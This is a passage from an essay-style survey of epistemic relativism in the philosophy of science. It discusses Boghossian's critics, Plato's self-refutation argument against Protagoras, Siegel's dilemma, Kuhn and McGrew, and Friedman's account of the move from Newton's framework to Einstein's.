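MacFarlane disputes the claim that Revelation could not have been one of Bellarmine's basic standards. He argues that basic standards give only provisional support and that people constantly weigh one against another. A straight stick looks bent in water, for example, but people who have pulled such sticks out before don't believe it is bent. On this view, Revelation gave Bellarmine one more standard to weigh. Boghossian answers that he objected only to weighing standards differently for the sky than for the Earth without a reason, not to conflicts between standards.

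But MacFarlane also mentions that Revelation was supposed to justify beliefs about earthly things. If Bellarmine let Scripture overrule eyesight on any subject that Scripture clearly addressed, he did not draw the arbitrary line that Boghossian describes. MacFarlane therefore seems right that Bellarmine's system could be coherent and still differ fundamentally from Galileo's. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, likewise argue that Boghossian distorts the symmetry between the two men, and they focus on how people decide between principles. None of this shows that the two ways of weighing evidence were equally good.

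### The same evidence from different starting points

MacFarlane's other objection is that basic standards are usually too vague to settle a case. Induction requires "often enough", but how often is enough depends on what a person already believes about the world. He suggests that justification may therefore depend on people's starting beliefs, as *subjective Bayesians* think. They allow people to begin with different probabilities but require everyone to revise them by the same rule:

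new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence.

The strength of evidence for a theory is how many times more probable an observation is if the theory is true than if it is false. Suppose Galileo begins with even odds that the Earth moves, while Bellarmine puts the probability at 1 in 10,000. They then make an observation that is 100 times more probable if the Earth moves than if it doesn't. The table shows how confident each should be after this observation and after two more, if all three are independent and equally strong.

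| Observations | Galileo | Bellarmine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.01% |
| One | 99% | 1% |
| Two | 99.99% | 50% |
| Three | 99.9999% | 99% |

After one observation, each man is justified given the probabilities he started with, although they still disagree. MacFarlane considers this a way of accepting that both were equally justified. Boghossian objects that if people may start with any probabilities they like, even the craziest beliefs can count as justified. He adds that Bayesians still have rules that apply to everyone, so they are not relativists in the sense he is attacking.

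The calculation supports relativism less than it first seems to. The first observation moves the two men further apart, but the next two bring them close together, and only someone who was completely certain at the start would never change their mind. The calculation does, however, assume that the men agree on how strong the evidence from each observation is, and people with different views about telescopes might not.

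### Boghossian's objection to the conclusion

Boghossian also argues that the conclusion makes no sense, however anyone reaches it. Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, defines epistemic relativism by three claims:

- *Non-absolutism*: there are no absolute facts about which information justifies which belief.
- *Relationism*: "This evidence justifies that belief" can be true only if it means that the evidence does so according to the epistemic system the speaker accepts.
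- *Pluralism*: there are many fundamentally different epistemic systems, and no facts make one of them more correct than the others.

This relativism is modeled on Einstein's discovery that two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference, such as a moving train. Boghossian thinks the comparison fails because a physicist can use a frame of reference without endorsing it, but people have to accept the standards they reason by.

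A relativist has to say that the statement "Galileo's observations justify Copernicus's theory" is not true as it stands. But an epistemic standard such as Observation is a more general statement of the same kind, so it is not true as it stands either. If both are false, relativists are reasoning by rules they believe to be false. If both are incomplete, like "Tom is taller than", the standard is only a fragment of a statement, and it is hard to see how anyone could accept it or be guided by it.

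Adding "according to the system I accept" to the statement that evidence justifies a belief completes it, but also turns it into a report of what that system implies. Someone can accept such a report while rejecting the system. A person who rejects Genghis Khan's values can agree that they permitted mass killing. Likewise, an atheist can agree that Bellarmine's standards supported a stationary Earth without having any reason to believe that the Earth is stationary. But people who say that evidence justifies a belief normally mean that there is a reason to hold it.

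Gideon Rosen tried to avoid the difficulty by linking standards to instructions, such as "If you have this evidence, believe that!" Instructions are neither true nor false, so people can follow them without believing them. Boghossian asked what makes an instruction a matter of evidence rather than manners or self-interest. Rosen suggested that people follow an instruction about evidence intending to drop it if it proves unreliable. Boghossian replied that an instruction is then correct if it is reliable, so the relativist can no longer say that no system is more correct than another. This objection applies beyond Rosen's proposal, because anyone who follows a standard to get things right has a reason to rank it above a less reliable one.

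### How critics answer Boghossian

Ram Neta accepts Boghossian's definition but disputes the premise that relativists cannot regard their own standards as true. His *In defense of epistemic relativism* (2007) argues for a thesis close to the one Boghossian attacks. As Boghossian reports the proposal, each standard refers to the system that contains it: "According to *this very system*, such evidence justifies such a belief." A relativist can accept this as true without saying that the evidence justifies the belief absolutely.

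Boghossian answers that the device makes every standard true. The standard "According to this very judgement, a belief and its opposite are both justified" would be as true as any sensible one, so nobody would have a reason to accept one system over the others. Neta also compares justification with grammar, since the same string of sounds may be grammatical in one system and not in another. Boghossian thinks this comparison is confused, because sounds are grammatical or ungrammatical only as part of a language, just as pushing a piece of wood across a table is a valid or invalid move only as part of a game.

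In *Fear of relativism?*, Wright (2008) criticizes relationism, the second part of the definition. He distinguishes judging by a standard from judging what a standard requires. For example, a historian who says that Roman law required a punishment is not recommending that punishment. Relativists therefore need not translate "This evidence justifies that belief" into a report about their own system. They can treat it as a complete statement that is true relative to some standards and false relative to others.

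Wright thinks this improves the relativist's position but leaves relativists with nothing new to say. Suppose a woman is considering a basic standard for the first time. Relativists say she is rationally free to accept it or not. Accepting it means taking it to be true, but it is not yet true relative to the standards she has. Relativists therefore need a sense of "true" that does not depend on the standards someone has already accepted. They can then apply that sense to ordinary judgements about evidence as well, so they no longer need relative truth. They are left with the claim that nothing rational constrains people's choice of basic standards, which philosophers have long debated under other names.

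Boghossian agrees with most of this but defends his definition. He thinks relativism about justification should be a claim about facts, not language, just as Einstein did not discover that simultaneity is relative by studying how people use the word "simultaneous". Their disagreement matters little to the four-step argument. Both think the relativist's main task is to make sense of accepting a basic standard that is no more correct than its rivals.

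Kalderon (2006) argues in *Epistemic Relativism* that the central argument of Boghossian's book fails, and that the book would not persuade people inclined to relativism even if its arguments worked on their own terms. The second complaint does not show that the arguments are unsound, because a sound argument can fail to persuade its intended readers.

### The Strong Programme and "anything goes"

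Two views that people often call relativist are compatible with thinking that some standards are better than others. One is the *Strong Programme*, an approach to explaining people's beliefs that the sociologists Barnes and Bloor developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Historians had often explained true beliefs by good reasoning, and looked for social causes only when people went wrong. Barnes and Bloor demanded the same kinds of explanation for true and false beliefs. On their approach, a historian who cites training and professional rivalry to explain why some chemists kept believing in phlogiston should ask whether such causes also led others to accept oxygen.

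This *symmetry* requirement concerns the causes of belief, and Sankey observes that it does not make justification depend on varying standards. The same physics can explain why one thermometer is accurate and another is five degrees out, but the second is still wrong. Barnes and Bloor were nevertheless relativists. Sankey notes that when they turned to standards themselves, they raised the worry about circular justification, so their relativism depends on the sceptic's argument as well as the symmetry requirement.

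According to *The Relativistic Legacy of Kuhn and Feyerabend*, Paul Feyerabend meant his slogan "anything goes", from *Against Method* (1975), as a retort to philosophers who insist on a single method for all of science, although it sounds like extreme relativism. He argued that scientists have broken every methodological rule at some time, and that they were sometimes right to do so because science could not otherwise have progressed. "Anything goes" is then the only rule left for someone who demands one with no exceptions.

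In Feyerabend's example, the early Copernicans broke the rule that a new theory should agree with accepted physics. But anyone who says they were right to break it is judging the result by some standard, such as better predictions. His examples are therefore evidence against rules without exceptions, but they do not show that all rules are equally good. A doctor may be right to give up a double-blind trial when a drug is plainly saving lives, but blinding is still a better rule than trusting testimonials.

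### Starting from particular cases

Sankey himself answers the relativist by attacking the third step, that no standard is better justified than another. He borrows his answer from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who thought the problem of the criterion arises only if people have to find a criterion before they can know anything. *Particularists* such as Chisholm start with particular things they know. The philosopher G. E. Moore had answered sceptics similarly by holding up his hands and saying, "Here is one hand, and here is another." Moore was surer that he had hands than he could be of any theory of knowledge that implied otherwise.

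Sankey adds that people can use such cases to test their standards. Someone could ask the Azande's poison oracle a hundred questions whose answers they already knew, and see whether it did better than chance. A standard that leads to the truth more often than another deserves more trust, and people can find out which one does without first proving either correct.

The relativist can answer that people also need standards to decide which cases they know. If Bellarmine had counted the Sun's motion among what he knew, he would have concluded that Galileo's methods lead people into error. Testing eyesight only by looking again is like checking a thermometer against its own readings. Sankey can reply that the test should use cases that both sides accept. Anyone who doubted the telescope could read an inscription on a distant tower through it, then walk to the tower to check. That would support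 the telescope, but it would not settle how much weight to give Scripture. Particularism therefore works best when the disputed method also applies to cases that nobody disputes.

Other relativists would accept much of what Sankey says about ranking standards. Kusch's *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism* examines Boghossian's claim that relativists are committed to pluralism, a commitment Boghossian says he finds in Rorty's pages on Galileo. Ashton's *Scientific Perspectives, Feminist Standpoints, and Non-Silly Relativism* (2020) takes three components of relativism from Kusch's work: beliefs are justified only relative to a system, more than one system is possible, and there is no neutral way to rank them. Ashton argues that a relativist should not say that all systems are equally valid, because this ranks them all in the same place, apparently from a viewpoint outside them.

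Ashton's main example is feminist standpoint theory, which holds that people who have experienced oppression, and reflected on it, can understand it better than those who have not. She thinks the theory is a form of relativism, even though it ranks some perspectives above others, because its supporters rank them from their own perspective. A relativist could answer Sankey similarly, agreeing that controlled trials are more reliable than oracles but adding that this judgement relies on standards not everyone accepts.

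That answer is consistent, and it avoids Boghossian's complaint that relativists must treat their own standards as no better than any others. But relativists must still explain what makes a ranking correct. If one method predicts eclipses more accurately than another, it does so whether or not anybody accepts the standards used to compare them. A relativist must then say either that such accuracy does not make a standard better, or that even the facts about eclipses depend on a system. Someone who rejects both claims can still be a relativist about how much accuracy matters compared with other aims, but not about which method predicts eclipses better.

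## Whether relativism about standards refutes itself

Relativists who say that every ranking of standards relies on standards that not everyone accepts must say the same about their own reasons for relativism. Critics since Plato have argued that the view therefore defeats itself, in one of two ways. One charge is that relativism contradicts itself and so can't be true. The other is that nobody could give an opponent a good reason to believe it, even if it is true. Similarly, a notorious liar who says "You have no reason to believe anything I tell you" may well be right, but nobody can accept this on the liar's word.

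### Plato's argument against Protagoras

Protagoras taught that "man is the measure of all things". Plato illustrates this with a wind that feels cold to one person but not to another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* explains. Plato's Protagoras holds that the wind is cold for the person who feels cold and not for the other, rather than asking which of them is right. Plato extends this from sensations to beliefs, so that whatever a person believes is true for that person.

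In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates then turns the doctrine on itself. Most people think it is false, and if Protagoras grants that everyone's opinions are true, he has to admit that those people are right. The argument seems to be:

1. Every belief is true.
2. Some people believe that statement 1 is false.
3. So their belief is true, and statement 1 is false.

This is valid, but Protagoras held something else. With the qualifier "true for" in place, the argument becomes:

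1. Every belief is true for the person who holds it.
2. Some people believe that statement 1 is false.
3. So statement 1 is false for those people.

Protagoras can accept this conclusion and keep his doctrine. Socrates includes the qualifier when he first states the doctrine in this passage, but drops it when he has Protagoras grant that all opinions are true. He brings it back when he concludes that the doctrine is "true to nobody", including Protagoras.

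Scholars disagree about why the qualifier disappears. Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, reports that Gregory Vlastos thought Plato had been careless. Myles Burnyeat found this hard to believe because Plato had been so careful a few lines earlier, and thought readers should supply the qualifier themselves. Gail Fine thinks the Protagoras of the dialogue believed all opinions were true without qualification, in which case the argument works as Plato wrote it.

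Erginel defends Plato's argument by asking whether the doctrine applies to itself. If it does not, and is true whatever anyone thinks, then so is "The wind is cold for Socrates if and only if Socrates believes it is", along with the same statement about every other person and belief. People would not be the measure of any of these truths. If instead the doctrine is true only for those who believe it, the relativist seems to treat relativism and its denial as equals, each true in its believers' private world. Erginel objects that anyone who describes the dispute in terms of private worlds has already sided with the relativist.

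That objection is correct, but it does not show that relativism contradicts itself. According to Thomas Bennigson, whom Erginel criticizes, relativists say that relativism is true in their own framework and false in the absolutist's, while absolutists say that it is false in both. Relativists can admit that they are describing the dispute from their own side, but they then have to give up any claim to be neutral between relativism and its denial.

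The phrase "true for" also needs explaining. Siegel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that people most readily understand "true for me" as a report of what the speaker believes. If that is all it means, Protagoras taught only that people believe what they believe, which nobody disputes. According to *Neo-Meilandian Truth-Relativism of a Weak Sort*, Jack Meiland suggested writing "true-for-W" with hyphens, so that "true" has no more independent meaning in it than "cat" has in "cattle". Siegel objected that the two cases are not alike. In any case, the hyphens only rule out one reading of the phrase and leave its meaning unexplained.

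Steven Hales accepts that the slogan "Everything is relative" refutes itself. A statement is absolute if it is true from every perspective. If the slogan is true from every perspective, it is absolute, so not everything is relative. If it is true from only some, then from another perspective something is absolute. Hales assumes that whatever is absolute from one perspective is absolute from all, so again not everything is relative. He therefore recommends a weaker thesis, that everything true is true relative to some perspective. Mitchell, in *Is Global Truth-Relativism Self-Refuting?*, rejects the assumption behind Hales's argument, and Bennigson's relativists would have to reject it too. Hales's weaker thesis is consistent, but it allows that some truths hold from every perspective, and these might include truths about which standards are good.

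### Relativism about justification only

Plato's argument concerns truth, but epistemic relativists only need to claim that justification is relative. They can grant that Siegel is justified, by his own standards, in rejecting relativism. That wouldn't make relativism false, because a justified belief can be false, like the traveller's belief about the train. They don't have to grant that Siegel is justified, either, since people can misapply their own standards.

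Relativists about standards escape Plato's argument because they do not claim that truth is relative, but they still have to explain why a method that predicts eclipses more accurately is not a better one.

Relativists also face a puzzle about disagreement, which Kusch takes from Boghossian. Suppose a relativist who trusts science meets Otto, who believes in ghosts because of fairy tales. The relativist judges that belief in ghosts is not justified, so anyone who says it is justified must be mistaken. But according to relativism, Otto has made no mistake, because his standards support the belief.

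Restoring the qualifiers removes the contradiction, as it did for Protagoras. Both people can agree that the belief is unjustified by scientific standards and justified by Otto's. They still disagree about whether ghosts exist, but no longer about whether anyone is justified in believing in them. Kusch mentions another reply, in which the relativist calls Otto mistaken when speaking as a user of scientific standards and faultless when speaking as a theorist. Boghossian answers that a person who holds both views at once suffers from "serious cognitive dissonance".

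### Siegel's dilemma

Siegel, whose book *Relativism Refuted* appeared in 1987, restated Plato's objection as a dilemma. As Zellner (1995) summarizes it in *Is Relativism Self-Defeating?*, relativists must either present their arguments as good by non-relative standards, which means abandoning relativism, or present them as good only relative to their own standards, which gives people with other standards no reason to listen. *Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* (2006) quotes Siegel's conclusion that "defending the doctrine requires one to give it up".

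Only one half of the dilemma involves a contradiction. Relativists contradict themselves if they say that some argument for relativism is good by standards that apply to everyone, whether or not everyone accepts them. But they can appeal only to local standards without contradiction, and at worst they fail to persuade. Siegel treats the whole dilemma as a proof of incoherence, and in *Relativism, truth, and incoherence* (1986) he found the arguments for that conclusion "as compelling as ever".

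Relativists can reply that their critics often share their local standards. According to Kusch, Boghossian rejects the traditional form of Siegel's objection for this reason. A relativist philosopher and an absolutist colleague, for example, both accept deduction and agree that a theory should not rest on circular reasoning. If the problem of the criterion supports relativism by those standards, the absolutist can't dismiss the argument as good only for relativists.

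This reply works only on people who share the relativist's standards, so a relativist who uses it cannot tell anyone with different standards that they ought to accept relativism. Even among people who share standards, those standards may favour the critic. Siegel and most relativists share enough standards to argue in detail, and Siegel thinks his argument is stronger.

Zellner suggests that relativists can also argue from standards they do not accept, as sceptics do. Suppose a gambler believes that a run of reds makes black more likely. A friend can use the gambler's own records to show that this rule has failed, even if the friend thinks such records prove nothing. Likewise, if absolutists' standards imply that no standard is absolutely correct, absolutists have a problem whatever the relativist believes. But this only shows that absolutists must change something. They might become sceptics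 rather than relativists, and relativists still need their own reasons for relativism.

Zellner thinks relativism survives Siegel's dilemma but that nobody could live by it, because it leads to "epistemic paralysis". Zellner's example is prediction. An engineer deciding whether a bridge will hold needs to trust one way of calculating over another, which is difficult if every way is equally correct. A relativist who ranks standards from within a system, as Ashton recommends, can trust the calculation, but then the relativist's everyday judgements about bridges become hard to distinguish from anyone else's.

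Boghossian makes a revised charge, which Kusch also reports. If no higher standard limits people's choice of standards, nobody is to blame for choosing ones that justify whatever they want to believe. An absolutist may then choose standards by which relativism is unjustified. This shows that relativism permits people to reject it, just as a law that guarantees free speech permits people to campaign against that law. This is embarrassing for relativism but not contradictory.

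### Historians who rely on evidence

Historians who argue that standards of evidence have varied must rely on evidence themselves. To show that phlogiston chemists expected a theory to explain why metals are alike, Kuhn had to read old books correctly and infer from them what chemists expected. If his methods have authority only for historians who accept them, it is unclear why anyone else should believe that standards have varied.

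But historians can rely on a good method even if it has changed over time. Someone with a modern ruler can discover that the old Paris foot was about two centimetres longer than the English one, although nobody used centimetres before the 1790s. So the claim that standards vary does not refute itself. The charge is serious only for historians who add that no standards of evidence are more correct than any others, including the ones they use to read documents. They then face Siegel's dilemma, because they must say for whom the documents are evidence.

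In *Scientific Progress, Relativism, and Self-Refutation*, McGrew brings a related charge against Kuhn. McGrew defines relativism about a field as the thesis that people can judge claims in it only by some set of standards, that rival sets exist, and that nobody can choose between them without begging the question. If the thesis covers all inquiry, it applies to itself, and any neutral reason for believing it would be a counterexample. If it covers only physics, a philosopher can defend it without difficulty. McGrew therefore has to show both that Kuhn was a relativist about science and that his relativism extended to philosophy.

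McGrew is not satisfied by Kuhn's claim that later scientific theories solve puzzles better. Kuhn said that an uncommitted observer with a list of criteria could tell the later theory from the earlier one. McGrew asks why anyone should accept the list if the winners of the last revolution wrote it. Kuhn also relied on the scientific community to judge progress, but communities can go badly wrong. A politically powerful group of Soviet scientists supported Trofim Lysenko's biological theories against the evidence, which set back Soviet genetics by two decades. McGrew adds that if rival paradigms have different puzzles, comparing their solutions is like asking whether a plan in chess is more effective than a tactic in Go.

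The example of Lysenko is a good objection to treating a community's verdict as final. The comparison with chess and Go is weaker, because rival scientists usually work on some of the same puzzles, as Lavoisier and the phlogiston chemists did.

McGrew has clear evidence that Kuhn applied his account to philosophy. In *Structure*, Kuhn wrote that scientists' habit of keeping a theory despite anomalies provides "counterinstances to a prevalent epistemological theory". He expected philosophers to adjust their theory to save it, as scientists do, and thought the counterinstances would do real damage only by helping a new account of science emerge. At a colloquium in 1965, he described his dispute with critics as an example of the incomplete communication he had found between rival scientists. McGrew concludes that, on Kuhn's own terms, nobody can defend Kuhn's view of science objectively, and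 calls this incoherent.

"Incoherent" is too strong. If McGrew is right, Kuhn could not prove his theory to philosophers who start from a different theory. His theory could still be true, and if it is, we should expect those philosophers to resist it.

Even the charge that Kuhn could not argue for his theory assumes that he and his critics shared no useful standards, which Kuhn did not say. Gary Gutting points out that Kuhn thought arguments between paradigms were circular only to the extent that the two sides disagree about problems and solutions. McGrew answers that Kuhn never specified how much such arguments can achieve. That is a fair complaint about the book, but Kuhn's 1977 essay, which McGrew does not discuss, names accuracy and scope among the values that rivals share.

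Philosophers can use those values too. Kuhn could argue that his account fits the history of astronomy better than the rule that scientists should drop a theory when a prediction fails. Astronomers kept Newton's laws even though predictions of the Moon's motion failed for decades. A follower of Popper might reply that the rule is about what scientists should do, not what they have done. Kuhn would recognize this as a dispute about what a theory of science has to explain. Both sides can still check what the astronomers did and whether it was wise.

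Barnes and Bloor are more exposed to the charge of self-refutation than Kuhn, because they call themselves relativists and present the Strong Programme as scientific. Schantz and Seidel (2011), in *The Problem of Relativism in the Sociology of (Scientific) Knowledge*, summarize Siegel's case against them. Other sociologists might give a different explanation of why people find certain beliefs credible. As scientists, Barnes and Bloor would want to say that the evidence supports their own explanation better. They can say this to rivals who accept the standards of sociology, but not to someone who rejects sociology as a way to study belief.

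### Making an exception for relativism

A relativist can avoid all these charges by exempting relativism from its own scope. Doppelt defends Kuhn in this way, as a relativist about science but not about philosophy. Lockie (2003), in *Relativism and Reflexivity*, agrees that weaker forms of relativism do not refute themselves, and applies the objection only to strong ones.

It is hard to explain why the exception stops there. If the argument for relativism is good by non-relative standards, those standards must include some rules of deduction and, if the argument relies on history, some rules for learning from evidence. Physicists use the same rules to test theories. A relativist about physics would have to show that philosophers and historians can settle their disputes by neutral standards while physicists can't, which is hard to believe because philosophers and historians disagree much more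 than physicists do. The exception is easier to defend in other areas. For example, someone can argue that standards of taste are relative without relying on taste.

### Truth that depends on who assesses it

John MacFarlane has developed a more precise notion of relative truth, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains by contrast with contextualism. Suppose Anna says "Keith knows the bank is open" on a day when little depends on the bank, and Keith's evidence is good enough for her purposes. Ben, who overhears her, will lose his house if he cannot make a payment today, so he would want better evidence.

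Contextualists think the speaker's standards determine whether the sentence is true. On their view, Anna spoke truly, and Ben has to agree that she did, although he could not truly say the same words himself. MacFarlane thinks the standards of the person assessing the sentence determine whether it is true. On his view, what Anna said is true as assessed by her and false as assessed by Ben, and it has no truth value apart from any assessor.

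This improves on "true for" because it does not reduce to what people believe. Ben can be wrong about whether Keith's evidence meets Ben's standards. Mitchell uses MacFarlane's framework to state a relativism about all truth, and argues that it does not refute itself. Relativism could be true as assessed by relativists and false as assessed by their critics, and no single assessor would have to accept both verdicts.

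One problem is that it becomes unclear what speakers are trying to do. The philosopher Gareth Evans objected that if the same utterance can be correct now and incorrect later, it is unclear what a speaker should aim at. Relativists can answer that speakers aim at what is true by standards they share with their listeners. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is then hard to see how people with different standards could communicate. Mitchell's relativist also has to accept that critics who call relativism false may be assessing it correctly.

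MacFarlane's account of "know" gives little support to epistemic relativism. Anna and Ben require different amounts of evidence because they have different things at stake, just as civil and criminal courts require different amounts for the same reason. Someone could accept his account and still think that there is a right amount of evidence for each purpose.

### Relativism as the denial of absolutes

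Kusch, who defends the relativism of Barnes and Bloor, suggests that many relativists are united by their opposition to absolutism. Absolutists might hold, for example, that every rational being ought to accept one particular set of standards, or that a final science would accept it. On this view, which Bloor shares, relativists deny only that any standards have this kind of authority, so they need no theory of relative truth.

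Relativists have a good answer to Siegel. Their denial of absolute standards would refute itself if only absolute standards could justify a belief, but relativists dispute this. A court can justify a verdict by rules of evidence that its country adopted and may later revise. In the same way, relativists can justify their denial by the best standards they have, without claiming that no others are possible.

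But many opponents of relativism could accept the same denial. Laudan thought even his own basic principle was open to revision. According to Schantz and Seidel, Siegel accepts that nobody can judge from outside every perspective. They report that he argues relativism does not follow, because people can still go beyond the perspective they have. If relativists mean only that all standards are human and open to revision, Siegel need not disagree. If they also mean that a revision can make a standard better only by someone's standards, they still have to say whether that holds for the change from absolutism to relativism.

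Kusch also considers treating relativism as a *stance*, which consists mainly of values and policies such as tolerance and intellectual humility. A policy is neither true nor false, so it cannot contradict itself. But tolerance and humility do not make anyone a relativist, since an absolutist can have both. So Kusch adds that the stance would also have to include commitments like those in the usual definitions of relativism, such as the claim that people can rank standards only by relying on other standards. Critics can ask the relativist to defend those commitments.

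## What objectivity can mean without a fixed method

Many relativists and many of their opponents agree that people may revise any standard of reasoning, but both still have to explain what makes a scientific result more than the opinion of those who accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes objectivity as the ideal that particular perspectives, value judgements, community bias and personal interests should not influence scientific claims, methods and results. A single scientific method might achieve this if everyone used it in the same way. If methods change, objectivity must have another source, and philosophers have proposed at least four.

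| Account | What makes a result objective | What has to stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Scientists reached it by methods that lead to truth | The aim of truth |
| Linked frameworks | It belongs to a framework that scientists reached by reasoned steps from the previous one | Enough of the old framework to connect it to the new one |
| Open criticism | It has survived criticism from different points of view | The conditions that make criticism effective |
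| Convergence | People who started with different opinions come to agree on it | A rule for learning from evidence |

### Methods that lead to truth

In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey starts from Kuhn's values, such as accuracy and simplicity. A theory's accuracy does not depend on the mind of the scientist judging it, so choosing a theory for its accuracy is more than a matter of taste. Sankey calls this a minimal kind of objectivity. The number of letters in a theory's name is also independent of anyone's mind, but it would be a bad reason to accept the theory. Sankey argues that a more robust objectivity requires a standard that also leads reliably to truth, by which he means agreement with a world that does not depend on what anyone believes.

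Sankey keeps Laudan's idea that methods are means to an end, but he takes that end to be truth. On his account, scientists can change their methods and remain objective, as long as the new methods also lead to truth.

It is hard to find out which methods lead to truth. Physicists can check a theory of quarks against quarks only by using instruments and further theories, whereas a weather forecaster can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather. Sankey accepts this and argues indirectly. He thinks it would be a miracle if a theory satisfied many methodological standards to a high degree and was still completely mistaken, so the best explanation of scientists' success is that their standards lead to truth.

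But accepting a claim because it is the best explanation itself relies on a methodological standard. People who doubt that good explanations are usually true have no reason to trust this one. Sankey could reply that a method can be reliable before anyone has shown that it is, just as a thermometer can be accurate before anyone has checked it. That is correct, so his account is a good definition of objectivity, but it gives little help to people who disagree about which method is reliable.

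Sankey also accepts that no rule determines how to weigh conflicting standards. He borrows an answer from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who thought a scientist must be an "impartial and faithful judge" and resist the vanity of treating rival theories more severely than his own. Impartiality removes one source of error, but two impartial astronomers in 1560 could still have disagreed about whether simplicity mattered more than agreement with accepted physics.

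Newton's theory of gravity is an awkward case for Sankey's argument. It satisfied scientists' standards extremely well for two centuries, but in Einstein's theory no force of gravity acts across empty space. Newton was partly right, so the case does not refute the argument, but a realist has to say what he got right.

### The passage from Newton to Einstein

Kant thought that Euclid's geometry and Newton's laws of motion expressed permanent features of human reason. After Einstein replaced both, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished between *a priori* principles that nobody can ever revise and those that scientists need before their empirical claims can have a definite meaning. Kant had combined the two ideas, but in 1920 Reichenbach gave up the first and kept the second. Friedman (2002), in *Kant, Kuhn, And The Rationality Of Science*, develops this into a theory of scientific revolutions.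 He calls the principles that scientists need *constitutive*, and he calls his view a *relativised a priori* because each framework has its own constitutive principles.

Under Newton's law of gravity, for example, all bodies accelerate towards one another. To test the law, an astronomer needs something to measure the acceleration against. It can't be another body, because the law implies that every body is accelerating. Astronomers can instead use any frame of reference in which Newton's laws of motion hold. The centre of mass of the solar system provides one to a very good approximation. The laws of motion therefore have to be in place before the law of gravity can be tested. Einstein's theory also has parts that must be in place before others can be tested.

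| Layer | Newton | Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Calculus and Euclid's geometry | Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces |
| Link to observation | The laws of motion | The principle of equivalence: bodies affected only by gravity follow the straightest possible paths through space and time |
| Empirical law | The law of gravity | Equations for how matter and energy curve space and time |

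The top two layers are constitutive, and a principle can move between layers in a revolution. Corfield points out in *change in status of principles* that flat space was constitutive for Newton but is only an approximately correct observation for Einstein.

If the constitutive principles change, it is unclear how anyone can argue for the new ones. Kuhn answered that later theories solve puzzles better. Friedman thinks this misses the problem, because nobody disputes that physicists' predictions have improved. He wants to explain how supporters of two frameworks can reason with each other, and his first answer is that the new framework contains the old one as an approximate special case.

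A ball thrown straight up and caught *T* seconds later illustrates this. According to Newton, gravity gives it a constant downward acceleration, *g*. According to Einstein, no force acts on the ball while it is in the air. It follows the straightest path through space and time, and for a short flight this is the path on which a clock carried by the ball would record the most time. Height and speed have opposite effects on the clock. At height *y* it runs faster than a clock on the ground by a fraction of about *gy*/*c*², where *c* is the speed of light. At speed *v* it runs slower by about *v*²/2*c*². Suppose the height of the ball after *t* seconds is

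*y* = *kt*(*T* − *t*),

which gives it a downward acceleration of 2*k*. Adding up both effects over the whole flight, the ball's clock gains

(*T*³/6*c*²)(*gk* − *k*²)

seconds on the clock on the ground. If *k* is small, the ball stays low and its clock gains little. If *k* is large, the ball moves so fast that the clock loses what it gained from height. The gain is greatest when *k* is *g*/2, and the downward acceleration is then *g*, as Newton said.

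The two clock formulas are approximations that are good when gravity is weak and the ball is much slower than light. More generally, Einstein's equations approach Newton's as the speed of light goes to infinity. The physicist Jürgen Ehlers made this precise in 1981 by describing both theories in a single geometrical language, with a number λ that equals 1/*c*² in Einstein's theory and zero in Newton's. Buchert and Mädler (2019), in their *Editorial Note* to the paper, report that he thought this let physicists compare the meanings of the two theories' basic concepts, "despite Kuhn and Feyerabend".

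The match is not complete. Buchert and Mädler note that some solutions of Newton's equations have no counterpart in Einstein's theory, and some of Einstein's have no Newtonian limit. The same equations can also be interpreted differently. Both theories can describe a universe of evenly spread dust moving apart, but in Einstein's theory space itself expands, while in Newton's the dust spreads through a fixed space. *Would Two Dimensions be World Enough for Spacetime?* (2017) likewise claims only that suitable sequences of Einstein's models converge to Newtonian ones, and shows that even this fails in a world with two dimensions instead of four. These gaps do not affect the ball, but they are a reason not to say that Einstein's theory simply contains Newton's.

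Friedman agrees with Kuhn that treating Newton's theory as a special case of Einstein's helps only in retrospect. Physicists who have learned Einstein's theory can use it to explain why Newton's worked, but nobody in 1900 could have used that explanation as a reason to change theories. So Friedman adds that scientists reach a new framework by transforming the old concepts step by step, guided by philosophical debates that people on both sides can follow.

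Einstein's step to curved geometry came from thinking about a spinning disc. His earlier theory, special relativity, implied that a moving measuring rod becomes shorter in the direction in which it moves. Rods laid around the rim shrink, and rods laid along the radius do not. More rods therefore fit around the rim, and the ratio of circumference to diameter is

π / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the speed of the rim. At 60% of the speed of light, the ratio is about 3.93 instead of 3.14. Hermann von Helmholtz had argued in the nineteenth century that people learn the geometry of space from the behaviour of rigid bodies. Anyone who agreed with him had to conclude that Euclid's geometry fails on the disc. Since Einstein treated the effects of acceleration and gravity as equivalent, he could then ask whether gravity also involves a different geometry.

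This explains how a physicist trained in the old framework could take the new one seriously, but not why that physicist had to accept it. Henri Poincaré had argued against Helmholtz that scientists choose a geometry by convention, and usually choose the simplest one. A follower of Poincaré could keep Euclid's geometry and say that motion distorts the measuring rods. Friedman claims only that philosophy can make a new framework "a rational and responsible option". To show that it was more than an option, physicists needed evidence that both sides could check, such as the orbit of Mercury, which Einstein's theory predicted correctly and Newton's did not.

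Friedman's account also fits mathematical physics better than other sciences. Lavoisier's chemistry does not turn into the phlogiston theory when some quantity becomes very large or very small. But chemists on both sides used weighing scales, and these were enough for them to argue about the gain in weight.

Fasol, in *A Fourfold Classification of Scientific Principles*, objects that Friedman calls very different things constitutive, from the calculus to the principle of equivalence. Fasol also points out that some assumptions do not belong to any one theory. For example, physicists before and after quantum mechanics assumed they could describe nature with mathematical regularities, although they came to accept statistical laws as well as exact ones. If Fasol is right, physicists on both sides of a revolution share more than Friedman's account of separate frameworks suggests.

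### Criticism within a community

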